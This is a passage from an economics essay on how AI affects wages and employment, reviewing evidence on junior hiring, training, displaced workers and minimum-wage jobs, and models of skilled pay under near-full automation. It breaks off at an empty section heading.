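
Job postings provide direct evidence that juniors have lost tasks. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that after 2023, AI-exposed tasks became less common in junior job postings at firms that had adopted AI, with no similar change in senior postings. They also did not find that seniors' tasks were moving into junior jobs, which would have to happen for beginners to benefit from catching up.

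Customer support, where AI helped novices so much, is also one of the occupations in which Brynjolfsson and colleagues find falling employment among young workers. Both findings can be true because an assistant that can suggest a good reply to a novice may soon be able to send the reply itself.

If firms are hiring fewer beginners mainly because AI now does their tasks, the pay gap between beginners and experienced workers should widen over the next ten years, as long as AI mostly takes junior work. The gap could narrow again if firms reorganise and let juniors with AI do more of what seniors do now. Past technologies often took years to change how firms divided up work, so this could still happen even though it hadn't by 2025.

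### Book knowledge and practical knowledge

Another explanation is that AI replaces the codified knowledge a new graduate brings from college but makes the tacit knowledge of an experienced colleague more valuable.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this by rating how much each occupation depends on the two kinds of knowledge. Employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations that need more codified knowledge. Employment of mid-career and senior workers grew faster in occupations that need more tacit knowledge. Only the tacit-knowledge result holds when they control for education, so the evidence that AI complements experience is stronger than the evidence that it replaces schooling.

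Lost tasks also explain the pattern in jobs that rarely require a degree better than this explanation does. Young workers in those jobs have little college knowledge for AI to replace, yet their employment has fallen in exposed occupations too, and the gap extends to workers up to age 30.

If this account is right, the college wage premium could keep shrinking over the next ten years while the pay gap between new and experienced workers grows within each occupation. But experienced workers would keep their advantage only while AI can't learn what they know. The assistant in the customer support study already seems to have learned some of the best agents' tacit knowledge from records of their chats.

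### Who pays for training?

An entry-level job is partly a trade of routine work for training. Suppose a trainee does routine work worth $50,000 a year and takes up $15,000 of a senior colleague's time. The firm breaks even if it pays the trainee $35,000. If AI can do the same routine work for $10,000, the trainee's work is worth only $10,000 to the firm. The firm would then lose $5,000 a year even if it paid the trainee nothing.

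The trainee might be willing to pay the firm $5,000 a year to start a good career. But many trainees have no savings, and a bank can't repossess a skill if the borrower doesn't repay. The firm won't want to cover the cost either if a competitor can hire the worker away afterwards. So training that would benefit everyone may not happen.

In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, Ide (2026) models the long-run consequences. People in the model live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. Each novice works for one expert and ends up as skilled as that expert, so novices accept lower pay to work for better experts. The very best experts pay their novices nothing and still have more applicants than they can take.

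When AI automates more entry-level tasks, output rises immediately because machines do those tasks more cheaply. But the best experts then need fewer novices. The rest work under weaker experts, learn less, and later have less to teach their own novices. The economy can therefore grow more slowly even if every novice still has a job.

There is an opposing effect. Suppose a top expert runs one project with four novices, and AI cuts the number needed to two. If the expert still runs one project, only two novices learn from them. If AI saves the expert enough time to run three projects, six do. Ide thinks early evidence on generative AI fits the first case better, but nobody has yet tracked whether juniors are moving to weaker mentors. The evidence that they are is mostly anecdotal reports of graduates joining smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them.

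### Do beginners still learn when AI helps them?

Juniors could also learn less at firms that keep hiring, if they rely on AI instead of thinking problems through. *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 133 patent lawyers at 11 US firms. The study randomly assigned some of the lawyers to get an AI drafting tool and training in how to use it, and followed both groups for three months. Independent attorneys then graded the work without knowing who had used AI.

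The AI tool improved patent lawyers' drafts by 0.34 standard deviations after ten days and 0.38 after ninety, enough to lift an average lawyer to about the 65th percentile. *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, reports that lawyers with less than seven years' experience improved most, which matches the early experiments.

At the end of the three months, everyone had to review and correct a patent draft without AI. Senior lawyers who had worked with the tool did 0.45 standard deviations better than seniors who hadn't. Juniors who had worked with it did no better on average, but more of them did well and more did poorly. According to The Signal, a newsletter, the researchers think people may need a foundation of expertise before they can turn AI's help into lasting skill. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ tackles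 Gen Z’s AI paradox* that Autor has warned young professionals about "the illusion of competence".

The result for juniors is very uncertain. Only 24 of them took the final test, and 7 of those had worked without AI. The standard error of the difference is therefore roughly 0.45 standard deviations, so juniors could have gained as much as seniors did. Nordqvist (2026) also reports, in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, that about a third of the lawyers did not complete the study. Google, which employs most of the researchers, paid for the study and supplied the tool.

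Other experiments give mixed results on whether the gains last. The consultants whom Wiles and colleagues studied were no better at technical questions when they had to answer without ChatGPT. But in a trial at the University of Minnesota, law students who used AI from the start of an assignment did better later even without it, according to *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, an interview with one of the researchers. Midwest Frontier AI reports that the comparison group used AI only for final editing. How people use AI may matter as much as how experienced they are. The law students had already spent at least a year learning the subject, while the consultants were working outside their field.

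### A shortage of experts in ten years?

If firms train fewer beginners now, there will be fewer experts later, which should raise experts' pay. Suppose an occupation has 100,000 experts, of whom 3,000 retire each year and are replaced by 3,000 newly trained people. If the number of newcomers stays 19% lower for ten years, the number of experts falls to 94,300. With unchanged demand and an elasticity of substitution of 1.6 between experts and other workers, experts' relative pay would rise by about 4%. If the number of newcomers were halved over the same period, experts' relative pay would rise by about 11%.

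The rise could be larger, because the figure of 1.6 comes from comparing all graduates with all other workers, and experienced surgeons and engineers are probably harder to replace than the average graduate. It would also take years to appear, because someone whom no firm hired in 2023 might not have become an expert until the early 2030s.

AI could easily cancel an effect of this size. In the example with 19% fewer newcomers, a fall of about 6% in relative demand for experts over the ten years would keep their relative pay unchanged. The shortage raises the skill premium only if AI keeps taking beginners' work for a decade without taking much of the experts' work, which seems doubtful at the current pace of progress.

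Even if experts became scarce, the college wage premium might still fall, because it is an average over all graduates, including those who never got the training to become experts and spent years in lower-paid work. A lawyer with twenty years' experience could earn more while the typical law graduate earns less.

Higher pay for experts would also give young people a stronger reason to accept low pay in return for training, which would ease the shortage. In Ide's model, trainees' pay can fall to zero. Real employers usually can't pay less than the minimum wage, so they would stop hiring trainees sooner than the model predicts. More young people might then have to pay universities for practical training, and those who couldn't afford it would miss out.

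## Are skilled workers being pushed into minimum-wage jobs?

The median US software developer earns about nine times the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. The table shows how far a developer's pay would have to fall to reach the median for all US jobs, $15 an hour (a round figure for the higher state minimums), and the federal minimum. The salaries are Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for May 2025, divided by 2,080 hours to give hourly pay.

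| | Median developer | Developer at the 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Annual pay | $135,980 | $82,460 |
| Hourly pay | $65.38 | $39.64 |
| Fall needed to reach the median US job ($24.51) | 63% | 38% |
| Fall needed to reach $15 | 77% | 62% |
| Fall needed to reach $7.25 | 89% | 82% |

A developer who lost the whole premium over the typical American worker would still earn more than three times the federal minimum.

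Researchers have so far measured much smaller falls in pay. The largest American estimate for exposed occupations, from Azar and colleagues, is a 10.8% relative fall in starting wages. A fall of that size would take the median developer to about $58 an hour. Pay would have to fall by that percentage 13 times in a row to reach $15, and 20 times to reach $7.25.

Pay might fall suddenly rather than steadily, though. In Autor and Thompson's model, it drops to the unskilled wage once machines can do the hardest task in an occupation. Even then, it would reach the legal minimum only if unskilled pay fell too.

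### Who earns the minimum wage?

In 2025, 844,000 Americans earned $7.25 an hour or less, about 1.0% of hourly workers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage and salary workers paid hourly rates*. Of these, 79,000 earned exactly $7.25. The rest reported earning less, which can be legal, and the figures leave out tips. Hourly workers are about 56% of all employees, so about 0.6% of all employees earn this little, assuming hardly any salaried employees do.

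Few workers earning the federal minimum wage or less resemble displaced professionals. Two fifths of these workers are under 25, and more than half work part-time. Another Bureau of Labor Statistics table shows that only 0.3% of hourly-paid managers and professionals earn the federal minimum or less.

The share has also been falling for decades. In FRED's *Employed* series, it was 13.4% in 1979 and 2.2% in 2006. It rose to 6.0% by 2010, after Congress raised the minimum wage, then fell to 1.3% in 2022 and 1.0% in 2025.

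Federal figures on minimum-wage workers are weak evidence against the claim that skilled workers are being pushed into minimum-wage jobs, because the federal minimum has stayed at $7.25 since 2009 while other wages have risen. By 2025, 30 states had set higher minimums, according to *Federal Minimum Wage* (Buchholz, 2025). A former accountant now earning the minimum wage in a state where it is $15 would not appear in the federal figures.

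### How skilled workers could crowd the bottom

Skilled workers could lower pay in low-wage jobs by taking jobs below their training. Suppose a bank lays off some analysts, who then apply for clerical jobs. An employer may prefer a former analyst to a clerk with a high school diploma at the same wage, so some clerks have to look for work in shops and kitchens. More people then compete for those jobs, which lowers pay even if AI can't cook or stock shelves.

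How far it falls depends on how many people arrive and how readily employers hire them. If N is the number of people in low-paid work and e is the elasticity of demand for their labour (the percentage rise in hiring when pay falls by one percent), then

pay = constant · N^(−1/e)

Goldman Sachs economists estimate that AI could displace 6 to 7% of US workers over the next decade (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the ‘scarring’ effects*). Suppose it displaces 6.5%, and the lowest-paid third of jobs pay $18 an hour on average.

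| Displaced workers who move into the lowest-paid third of jobs | Extra workers there | Pay if e is 1 | Pay if e is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third of them | 6.5% | $16.90 | $15.87 |
| All of them | 19.5% | $15.06 | $12.60 |

The bottom row is an extreme case, because many displaced workers would find better jobs. Even then, pay would stay well above the federal minimum wage, though it would be at or below the minimum in a state that sets it at $15.

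### Graduates after 2000

The main precedent for skilled workers crowding into less skilled jobs began around 2000. *The Great Reversal in the Demand for Skill and Cognitive Tasks* (Beaudry, Green and Sand, 2016) used US survey data up to 2013 to compare three groups of jobs: cognitive (managers, professionals and technicians), routine (mostly clerical, sales and production workers) and manual (labourers, drivers and service workers).

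The share of graduates aged 25 to 34 in cognitive jobs rose by 3.3 percentage points during the 1990s, then fell by 3.1 points during the 2000s as graduates moved back into routine and manual work. People with only a high school diploma moved further down the job ladder or out of work. The share of those aged 25 to 54 who had a job fell from 78% in 1996 to 71% in 2013, although their average real wage was about the same in both years.

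Beaudry and colleagues think that information technology caused both the rise and the fall. Firms needed skilled people to build new computer systems and reorganise work around them, but fewer to maintain them afterwards. In their model, the stock of such systems, Ω, changes according to

dΩ/dt = L − δΩ

where L is the amount of skilled work and δ is the rate at which systems wear out. Suppose firms add 10 systems a year for ten years, each system takes one unit of skilled work, and 5% wear out each year. Near the end of the ten years, firms need about 15 units of skilled work a year, 10 for expansion and 5 for replacements. Once they have their 100 systems, they need only 5.

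Employment in business services, which includes many of the consultants and computer firms that build such systems, fits this account. The share of young graduates working there rose from about 17% in 1990 to 30% in 2000, then fell to 24% by the end of the 2000s. If AI follows the same course, some of the current demand for people who can build it into companies will be temporary.

Trade and offshoring are other possible explanations. After China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, imports displaced many American factory workers, who may have crowded into service jobs. Companies also moved some graduate work to India. Beaudry and colleagues reply that Chinese factory goods are unlikely to have reduced demand for managers and professionals, and that about two thirds of the shift of young graduates out of cognitive jobs happened within industries. They accept that trade may have contributed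 and that they can't prove the change was more than a long downturn.

The wage evidence is also less clear than the employment evidence. After adjusting for workers' age, sex and education, pay in cognitive jobs still rose by about 2% between 2000 and 2010. To conclude that employers were paying less for the same skill, Beaudry and colleagues have to assume that workers in those jobs had become more able in ways the data don't record.

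*Recent Flattening in the Higher Education Wage Premium* (Valletta, 2016) compares two explanations for why the graduate wage premium stopped rising. One is job polarisation, the shift away from middle-paid jobs, and the other is skill downgrading, a fall in demand for advanced cognitive skills. The paper finds that both contributed.

With the same adjustments, average pay in manual jobs, which are at the bottom of the pay scale, rose by about 1% over the decade. The larger harm to less educated people seems to have been lost employment. Beaudry and colleagues calculate that the US employment rate would have been at most about 5% higher if demand for cognitive work had kept growing as it did before 2000.

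### Where displaced workers go

Goldman Sachs published the most widely reported figures on displaced workers in April 2026. Its economists followed more than 20,000 people in two generations and identified the occupations where technology had cut employment most in each decade since 1980. People who lost jobs in those occupations took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers. Their new jobs paid over 3% less in real terms than their old ones, while people displaced from more stable occupations had "negligible losses", according to HR Grapevine (2026).

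The gap widened afterwards. Lichtenberg reports that over ten years, these workers' real earnings grew by nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who had never lost a job. For example, if the others' earnings grew by 20%, these workers' earnings grew by about 10%, which left them about 8% behind. Goldman attributes the initial loss mainly to people moving into more routine jobs that needed less analysis and fewer social skills.

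These results are about four decades of earlier technology, although some news reports, such as Tech Newsday's *AI layoffs are leading to longer job searches and lower pay* (2026), presented them as being about workers who had lost jobs to AI. AI could be harder on skilled workers. In the past, young, urban and college-educated people lost only about half as much as others, partly because they moved into more analytical work, but AI can now do much of that work too.

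More recent official data cover job losses from all causes. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026) counts 3.3 million people who, between 2023 and 2025, lost jobs they had held for at least three years, up 746,000 from the previous survey. By January 2026, 66% had found work again. About 49% of those who had lost a full-time job and found another earned at least as much as before, down from 62% two years earlier, according to Distribution Strategy Group's *Manufacturing Worker Displacement Jumps, Raising Demand Questions for Distributors*.

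This is clearly worse than before, and displaced workers now often take a pay cut. But manufacturing accounts for 215,000 of the extra job losses, and AI probably had little to do with most of those. The figures also don't measure how many people ended up near the minimum wage.

*AI-Accelerated Occupational Decline and the Mobility Trap* (Song, Brand and colleagues, 2026) covers only occupations with high AI exposure. It looks at people who changed occupation between 2018 and 2024, and uses official projections to classify their old and new occupations as growing, stable or shrinking. According to the abstract, nearly 70% of workers from occupations projected to shrink moved sideways or down.

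In the paper, that figure applies only to people who moved from one shrinking occupation to another. Among everyone who left a shrinking occupation, about 41% moved to one with median pay at least 5% higher, compared with 34% of people who left stable occupations and 31% of those who left growing ones.

The percentages are also a model's predictions for white workers aged 35 to 56 with only a high school diploma, so we can't infer much from them about lawyers or software developers. Most of the period was before ChatGPT's release, so an occupation with high AI exposure could have been shrinking for other reasons.

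In unadjusted figures from Song and colleagues, 38% of people who left shrinking occupations went to another shrinking one and about 28% went to a growing one. They also report that people in shrinking occupations are 5.2 times more likely to move to another shrinking occupation than to a growing one, but that figure is an odds ratio from a model that uses people leaving stable occupations as its benchmark and adjusts for the number of jobs in each occupation. Moving to a growing occupation is therefore much easier than the 5.2 figure suggests.

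In *Are workers changing their career strategy because of AI?*, Magrini, an economist at the labour-market data company Lightcast, used millions of online profiles to see which job Americans took after working as a software engineer, a translator or a search-engine optimisation specialist. In 2023–2026, after ChatGPT's release, half of the software engineers moved to another software engineering job, about the same share as in 2019–2022. The share who moved into engineering management fell from 8% to 6%, and the share who founded a company rose from 2% to 3%.

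These figures show slower promotion but no large-scale move into low-paid work. However, the data would tend to miss the people who have done worst. An engineer driving for a delivery app may not list that on a professional profile, and someone who hasn't found another job has no new job to list. "Founder" can also describe a person looking for clients after a layoff.

Azar and colleagues found that workers in exposed occupations are changing employers less often, which may also keep the number of people moving low. Workers have good reason to stay if they expect a worse job elsewhere.

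### Graduates in jobs that don't need a degree

In the third quarter of 2026, 42.5% of recent US graduates (aged 22 to 27) with jobs were in occupations that typically don't require a degree, according to the local news report *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026). The figure comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which calls these graduates underemployed.

This is a small change. The New York Fed had also reported 42.5% for the end of 2025, the highest since 2020, and Quartz (2026) gives 41.5% for the first quarter of 2026. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* describes the rise over the past three years as slight. A large share of young graduates worked in such jobs long before AI could have pushed them there, including at least a third of new graduates in every cohort that Beaudry and colleagues studied.

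Underemployment also covers well-paid jobs that don't require a degree. The New York Fed used to report how many underemployed graduates had low-wage jobs, but it stopped updating that series in 2023. Its current figures therefore can't show whether more graduates are now earning close to the minimum wage.

Some higher estimates are misleading. One widely quoted study found that 52% of recent graduates were underemployed, as were 45% of graduates ten years after finishing. Wildavsky (2026) points out in *The Misplaced Panic Over "Underemployed" College Graduates* that the study left out everyone who had gone on to a further degree, about 38% of graduates. If none of them were underemployed, the ten-year figure would fall to about 28%.

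Economists also disagree about why young graduates are struggling. The Economic Policy Institute blames low hiring across all industries, including those that employ few graduates. New York Fed research reported by CBS News attributes most of the rise in young graduates' unemployment to remote work, which makes it harder to train beginners.

The closest evidence linking AI to skilled workers taking lower-paid jobs is still the Census Bureau's finding that more graduates with majors exposed to AI started out in lower-paying industries such as restaurants and retail, though for some this was temporary.

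### When people move up as well as down

Hosseini and Lichtinger's model predicts the opposite of crowding, with pay at the bottom rising as people leave for better jobs.

AI can help some workers leave low-paid jobs while pushing others into them. Suppose 3 million people leave low-paid jobs because AI helps them do office work, and 2 million former professionals move into low-paid jobs. The low-paid sector then has a million fewer workers, so pay there tends to rise, but the former professionals may still have lost half their income. If the numbers were reversed, pay in the sector would tend to fall, even though 2 million people had moved into better jobs.

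In Beaudry and colleagues' model, workers of every education level move into more skilled jobs while firms are building new systems, then into less skilled ones once the building slows. The direction depends on how many skilled jobs the economy has, as well as on how easy those jobs are to learn. A waiter who has learned basic accounting from AI can't move into an accounting job if firms also use AI to do their accounts.

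Pay data so far show little sign that displaced professionals are crowding into low-paid jobs. Real pay for Americans without a bachelor's degree has risen since 2022, while graduates' real pay has fallen. If many professionals had moved into low-paid work, they should have put downward pressure on non-graduates' pay. Higher state minimum wages and the post-pandemic labour shortage may have hidden some of that pressure, so crowding could still be happening on a small scale.

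### What a minimum wage does when demand falls

A minimum wage can stop pay from falling, but it can't make employers hire everyone who wants work at that pay. Suppose 1,000 people in a town do low-paid work for $16 an hour, and 200 former office workers start looking for the same jobs. If the elasticity of demand for labour is 1, employers spend a total of $16,000 an hour on wages, whatever the hourly rate.

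| Legal minimum | Hourly pay | People with jobs | People without jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7.25 | $13.33 | 1,200 | 0 |
| $15 | $15.00 | 1,067 | 133 |

With the federal minimum wage, everyone finds work and pay falls by a sixth. Pay falls much less with a $15 minimum, but 133 people have no job. They are likely to be the less educated, if employers prefer the former office workers at the same wage.

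Beaudry and colleagues' model has a similar wage floor, set by what people could produce at home rather than by law. Nobody accepts a routine job that pays less than that, so when demand for routine work falls, its pay stays at the floor and the number of jobs shrinks. This would help explain why employment fell so much among less educated Americans after 2000 while the average wage of those still working changed little.

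A minimum wage doesn't always eliminate jobs, but one that is harmless today could do so after a large fall in demand for labour. An employer with power over pay may pay $14 an hour to a worker who adds $18 of value. A $15 minimum gives that worker a raise, and the employer still has a reason to keep the job. But if AI or more workers crowding into the occupation reduces the value of the work to $14.50 an hour, the employer loses money at $15 and has a reason to cut the job.

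If that were already happening to young graduates, more of them should be out of work. Fairlie and Wu checked this with a broader unemployment rate that also counts people who want a job but aren't searching for one. For recent graduates, this rate is nearly two percentage points higher than the standard one, but even it did not rise significantly in summer 2026.

Minimum-wage laws generally don't cover self-employed people, and official counts of minimum-wage workers leave them out. Suppose a former analyst delivers food as an independent contractor, takes in $18 an hour and spends $7 on fuel and the car. The remaining $11 would be illegally low pay for most employees in a state with a $15 minimum. In the Citrini scenario, displaced professionals move into this kind of gig work.

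## What would happen to wages if AI could do nearly all skilled work?

Displaced professionals will crowd into low-paid work only if AI leaves too few skilled jobs. So far AI has taken over some tasks in exposed occupations, such as much of the coding in programmers' jobs, and people still do the rest. Several economists have worked out what would happen to pay if AI could do nearly everything skilled workers do.

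### When AI replaces skilled workers

David Bloom and three other economists built a simple model of this case in *Artificial Intelligence and the Skill Premium*. In the model, robots can replace low-skilled workers and AI can replace high-skilled ones. Output is

Y = K^α · [b·U^γ + (1 − b)·S^γ]^((1 − α)/γ)

U = [b1·Lu^θ + (1 − b1)·P^θ]^(1/θ)

S = [b2·Ls^φ + (1 − b2)·G^φ]^(1/φ)

- U is all low-skilled work, which low-skilled workers (Lu) and robots (P) do together.
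- S is all high-skilled work, which high-skilled workers (Ls) and AI (G) do together.
- K is ordinary capital such as buildings and machinery, and α is its share of income.
- θ, φ and γ measure how easily firms can replace low-skilled workers with robots, high-skilled workers with AI, and low-skilled work with high-skilled work. A value of 1 means perfect substitutes.
- b, b1 and b2 are weights.

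If only the amount of AI changes, the skill premium depends on S alone:

ws/wu = constant · S^(γ − φ)

AI therefore lowers the skill premium if φ is greater than γ. AI competes directly with high-skilled workers, but with low-skilled workers only to the extent that firms can use high-skilled work in place of low-skilled work.

Suppose high-skilled workers earn twice as much as low-skilled ones, γ is 1/3, and AI doubles S.

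| φ | Elasticity of substitution between AI and high-skilled workers | Pay ratio after S doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1.33 | 2.12 |
| 1/3 | 1.5 | 2.00 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 1.78 |
| 1 | Perfect substitutes | 1.26 |

Bloom and colleagues set φ at 1/2. In their simulation, the ratio of high-skilled to low-skilled pay falls from 2.00 with no AI to 1.52 when the stock of AI is worth twice as much as the country's industrial robots. Their formulas imply that high-skilled pay falls by about 15% and low-skilled pay rises by about 12%.

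The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. The simulation counts workers in persons and AI in dollars, with weights not fitted to data. If it counted AI in thousands of dollars and nothing else changed, the ratio would fall by only about 1%.

The formula also implies that if S keeps growing, high-skilled workers will eventually earn less than low-skilled ones. Real workers would take low-skilled jobs before that happened, putting downward pressure on pay in those jobs too.

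### AI's price as a ceiling on pay

When AI and a worker are perfect substitutes, no firm will pay the worker more than it would pay for AI to do the same work. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), workers whom AI can replace earn a wage equal to AI's price as long as firms use both. If AI can do an hour of a developer's work for $30, including the cost of checking it, the developer can't earn more than $30 an hour for that work, however long they trained.

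This ceiling could fall quickly. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calculates that if computing costs keep falling fourfold each year, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. The table applies the same rate to an hour of a developer's work that AI does for $1,000 today.

| Years from now | Cost of AI doing an hour's work | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | |
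| 2 | $62.50 | Median US developer: $65.38 |
| 3 | $15.63 | Higher state minimum wages: about $15 |
| 4 | $3.91 | Federal minimum wage: $7.25 |

AI would barely affect this developer's pay for two years, and then the most the developer could earn would fall by three quarters in one year. AI costs may fall more slowly than this, according to the paper, because more advanced models could need much more computing power.

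Workers could keep their jobs by accepting wages as low as the cost of AI. In *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), a firm's saving from automating a task is the wage minus the cost of AI, so the incentive to automate disappears as pay falls to that cost. But once AI costs less than the minimum wage, workers can't legally match it, so firms stop hiring people for that work instead of paying them the minimum.

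### Comparative advantage

Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, argues that people would still have work even if AI were better at everything, because of comparative advantage, the principle that producers gain by specialising in whatever requires them to give up the least other output. *AGI will not make labor worthless*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of skilled workers who would be better than anyone else on an assembly line but can't teach at a university while they work there.

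Suppose an hour of computing time can produce either $1,000 worth of drug research or ten sets of accounts, and a human accountant completes one set an hour. Using AI for one set means giving up $100 worth of research, so it makes sense to pay the accountant up to $100 an hour, even though AI is ten times as fast.

Now suppose companies build so many chips that an hour of computing time is worth only $50 in its best other use. Using AI for a set of accounts then means giving up $5, so the accountant can't earn more than $5 an hour. The accountant still has a comparative advantage in accounting, but their maximum pay has fallen by 95%.

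The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether computing power will stay scarce relative to its valuable uses. When Smith reposted the essay two years later, he stressed that he had said only that plentiful, well-paid jobs were possible. *Why I'm worried about job loss* points out that we can't infer from comparative advantage how many jobs there will be, what they will pay or who will get the gains. *On comparative advantage and AGI* draws a comparison with horses, which people still keep, largely for entertainment, but in far smaller numbers than before the car. Barnett warns that wages could fall below what people need to live on.

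### Could workers as a group still gain?

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo is more optimistic about average pay. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the ability to do all valuable work with a finite amount of computing power ("compute"). He assumes that compute grows without limit and that the amount each task needs eventually stops falling.

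He divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. If output keeps growing without more bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, the value of that work rises without limit. Supplementary work, which might include the arts and hospitality, doesn't have to increase for output to keep growing. AI eventually does all kinds of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, but some supplementary work may be left entirely to people.

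If all work is bottleneck work, output in the long run is

Y = A · (Q + H)

- Q is the total amount of compute.
- H is the amount of compute that could replace all human workers.
- A is the output that one more unit of compute produces.

Each worker earns A times the compute needed to replace them at the task where AI needs the most compute. If A is $2 an hour per unit of compute, an accountant whom 10 units can replace earns $20 an hour, and a nurse whom 25 units can replace earns $50. The skill premium then depends on how much compute it takes to replace each worker, and the length of their training no longer matters in itself. People who do supplementary work that AI doesn't do earn less than A times the compute needed to replace them, because otherwise firms would automate the work.

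Total pay stays constant in the long run while output grows with Q, so workers' share of income approaches zero. If H is 100 units, workers get half of all income when Q is 100 and 1% when Q is 9,900.

Restrepo still finds that total wages can't end up below their level before AI. If they did, a group of workers could set up a zone without AI, produce what they used to, and earn their old pay. But this argument holds only if the workers don't need land, energy or other scarce resources that AI companies also want. The finding is also about total pay, so particular skilled workers can lose heavily.

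The speed of those losses depends on what limits automation. If compute is scarce, firms automate gradually and each group's pay changes smoothly. If compute is plentiful but AI can't yet do a task, pay can fall suddenly when a new model can. When AI takes over the last task that only a particular group could do, that group loses all the extra pay it earned from being scarce.

In *Discussion*, a published comment on Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) consider the gain to workers much less certain. Restrepo compares full automation with an economy that has none, whereas today's economy is already partly automated. They also doubt that compute will keep growing so easily. The yearly improvement in ordinary processors' performance per dollar slowed from 48% in 1994–2004 to 8% in 2008–2013, although specialised AI chips kept improving for longer.

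### Why pay could rise and then collapse

The starting point also matters in the model in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024). The model divides all work into small tasks, which AI and other machines take over in order of complexity. Every task is necessary for output, so people become more valuable when machines do more of the other tasks. But as machines take over more tasks, workers also have to crowd into those that remain.

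In their simulations, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, and output is

Y = A / [F²/K + (1 − F)²/L]

where F is the share of tasks that machines can do, K is capital, L is labour and A is productivity. This holds until pay falls to the return on a unit of capital, where it stays. The table uses the formula with ten units of capital per worker and A set to 1.

| Tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Workers' share of income |
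|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 100% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Pay collapses well before machines can do everything. It is no lower under full automation than with no automation, as Restrepo would predict, but almost 80% below its peak. Both papers can therefore be right, but the fall from the peak matters more to someone working in a partly automated economy.

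More capital raises pay as long as people still have enough tasks to themselves, so the result depends on a race between automation and investment. Korinek and Suh simulate four versions:

- Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year. Output grows by about 2% a year, and wages rise indefinitely.
- Machines can do everything within 20 years. Wages rise slightly and then collapse before the 20 years are up, while output growth reaches 18% a year.
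- Machines can do everything within five years. Wages collapse after about three.
- Machines take over many tasks quickly, but some remain very hard to automate. Wages collapse, then start to recover around year nine, once there is enough capital to make labour scarce again.

In a version of the model with limited land or minerals, wages eventually fall to the return on capital even if automation is slow. If AI also speeds up research, faster technological progress can raise wages again after a collapse.

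In the version of Korinek and Suh's model where workers differ in skill, a shrinking group at the top earns more and more while everyone else's pay falls to the return on capital. The pay gap between the best experts and other workers could therefore grow enormously before AI can do the experts' work too.

AI might also be able to do the new tasks that optimists might expect to keep appearing, as they did in the past. Korinek and Suh argue that a new job mostly combines basic mental tasks that people already did, so an AI that could do all of those could also do the new job.

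### How replaceable do workers have to be?

Wabenga Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, is more optimistic about wages. In this model, the percentage change in the average wage when the stock of AI grows by 1% is

[(1 − α) − (1 − 1/σ)] · s

- α is ordinary capital's share of income.
- σ is the elasticity of substitution between workers and AI.
- s is AI's share of the income that workers and AI earn together.

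The first part, (1 − α), is the productivity effect, and the second is the displacement effect. The wage falls only if σ is above 1/α, which is about 3 when α is 0.33. Workers' share of income falls whenever σ is above 1. With σ at 2 and s at about 0.21, 10% more AI raises the average wage by about 0.35% and output by about 1.4%.

Wabenga Yango thinks a σ above 3 is implausible, because most estimates of how easily capital replaces labour are below 1.3. But those estimates are based mainly on earlier machines, which couldn't do most skilled work. An AI that could do nearly all of it would be a much closer substitute for skilled workers. If σ were 10 and s stayed the same, 10% more AI would lower the wage by about 0.5%. The model also treats all workers as one group, so skilled pay could fall while the average rises.

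### Physical work

Even if AI could do every desk job, people might still have to do most physical work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) adds this possibility to Restrepo's model. Moravec's paradox is the observation that some things people do easily, such as walking and handling objects, are harder to automate than things people find difficult, such as mathematics. If robots can never do some essential physical tasks, workers in Bara's model keep a constant share of income however much computing power there is.

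Suppose half of all workers do desk jobs and half do physical jobs, each group earns half of all income, and the elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of work is 1. AI then takes over all desk work, and the former desk workers move into physical jobs, where they are as productive as anyone else.

| Desk work done by AI, compared with what people did before | Pay of all workers, compared with average pay before | Workers' share of income |
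|---|---|---|
| The same amount | −29% | 50% |
| Twice as much | No change | 50% |
| Eight times as much | +100% | 50% |

The skill premium between the two groups is zero in every row. Pay depends on how much more desk work AI does than people used to do, because abundant design, planning and accounting make each builder or nurse more valuable.

In Bara's numerical example, AI can do all desk work after about 11.5 years but can't do all physical work until about year 92. Those dates depend on rough guesses, including compute growth of only about 22% a year. If effective compute quadrupled every year instead, the gap would shrink from about 80 years to less than 12. Someone who retrained as an electrician might then find in mid-career that AI can do that job too.

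Physical skills could earn more than desk skills during that period, but the evidence from 2026 doesn't yet show a boom in pay for the trades. The Burning Glass Institute, a think tank, found that the unemployment gap between workers with and without a college education had shrunk. Guastella (2026) replies in an opinion piece, *What's the truth about the blue-collar job "boom"?*, that unemployment is still about 4.7% for people who never went to college, compared with 2.7% for college-educated workers. More than a third of the new jobs in the latest employment report were in low-wage sectors such as food service.

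Guastella also disputes that workers without a degree are catching up on pay, but he accepts that the college wage premium has fallen sharply, which means they are catching up. None of these figures separates electricians and plumbers from waiters and shop assistants, so they can't show whether physical skill or low-paid work in general is becoming more valuable.

### Trust, responsibility and direction

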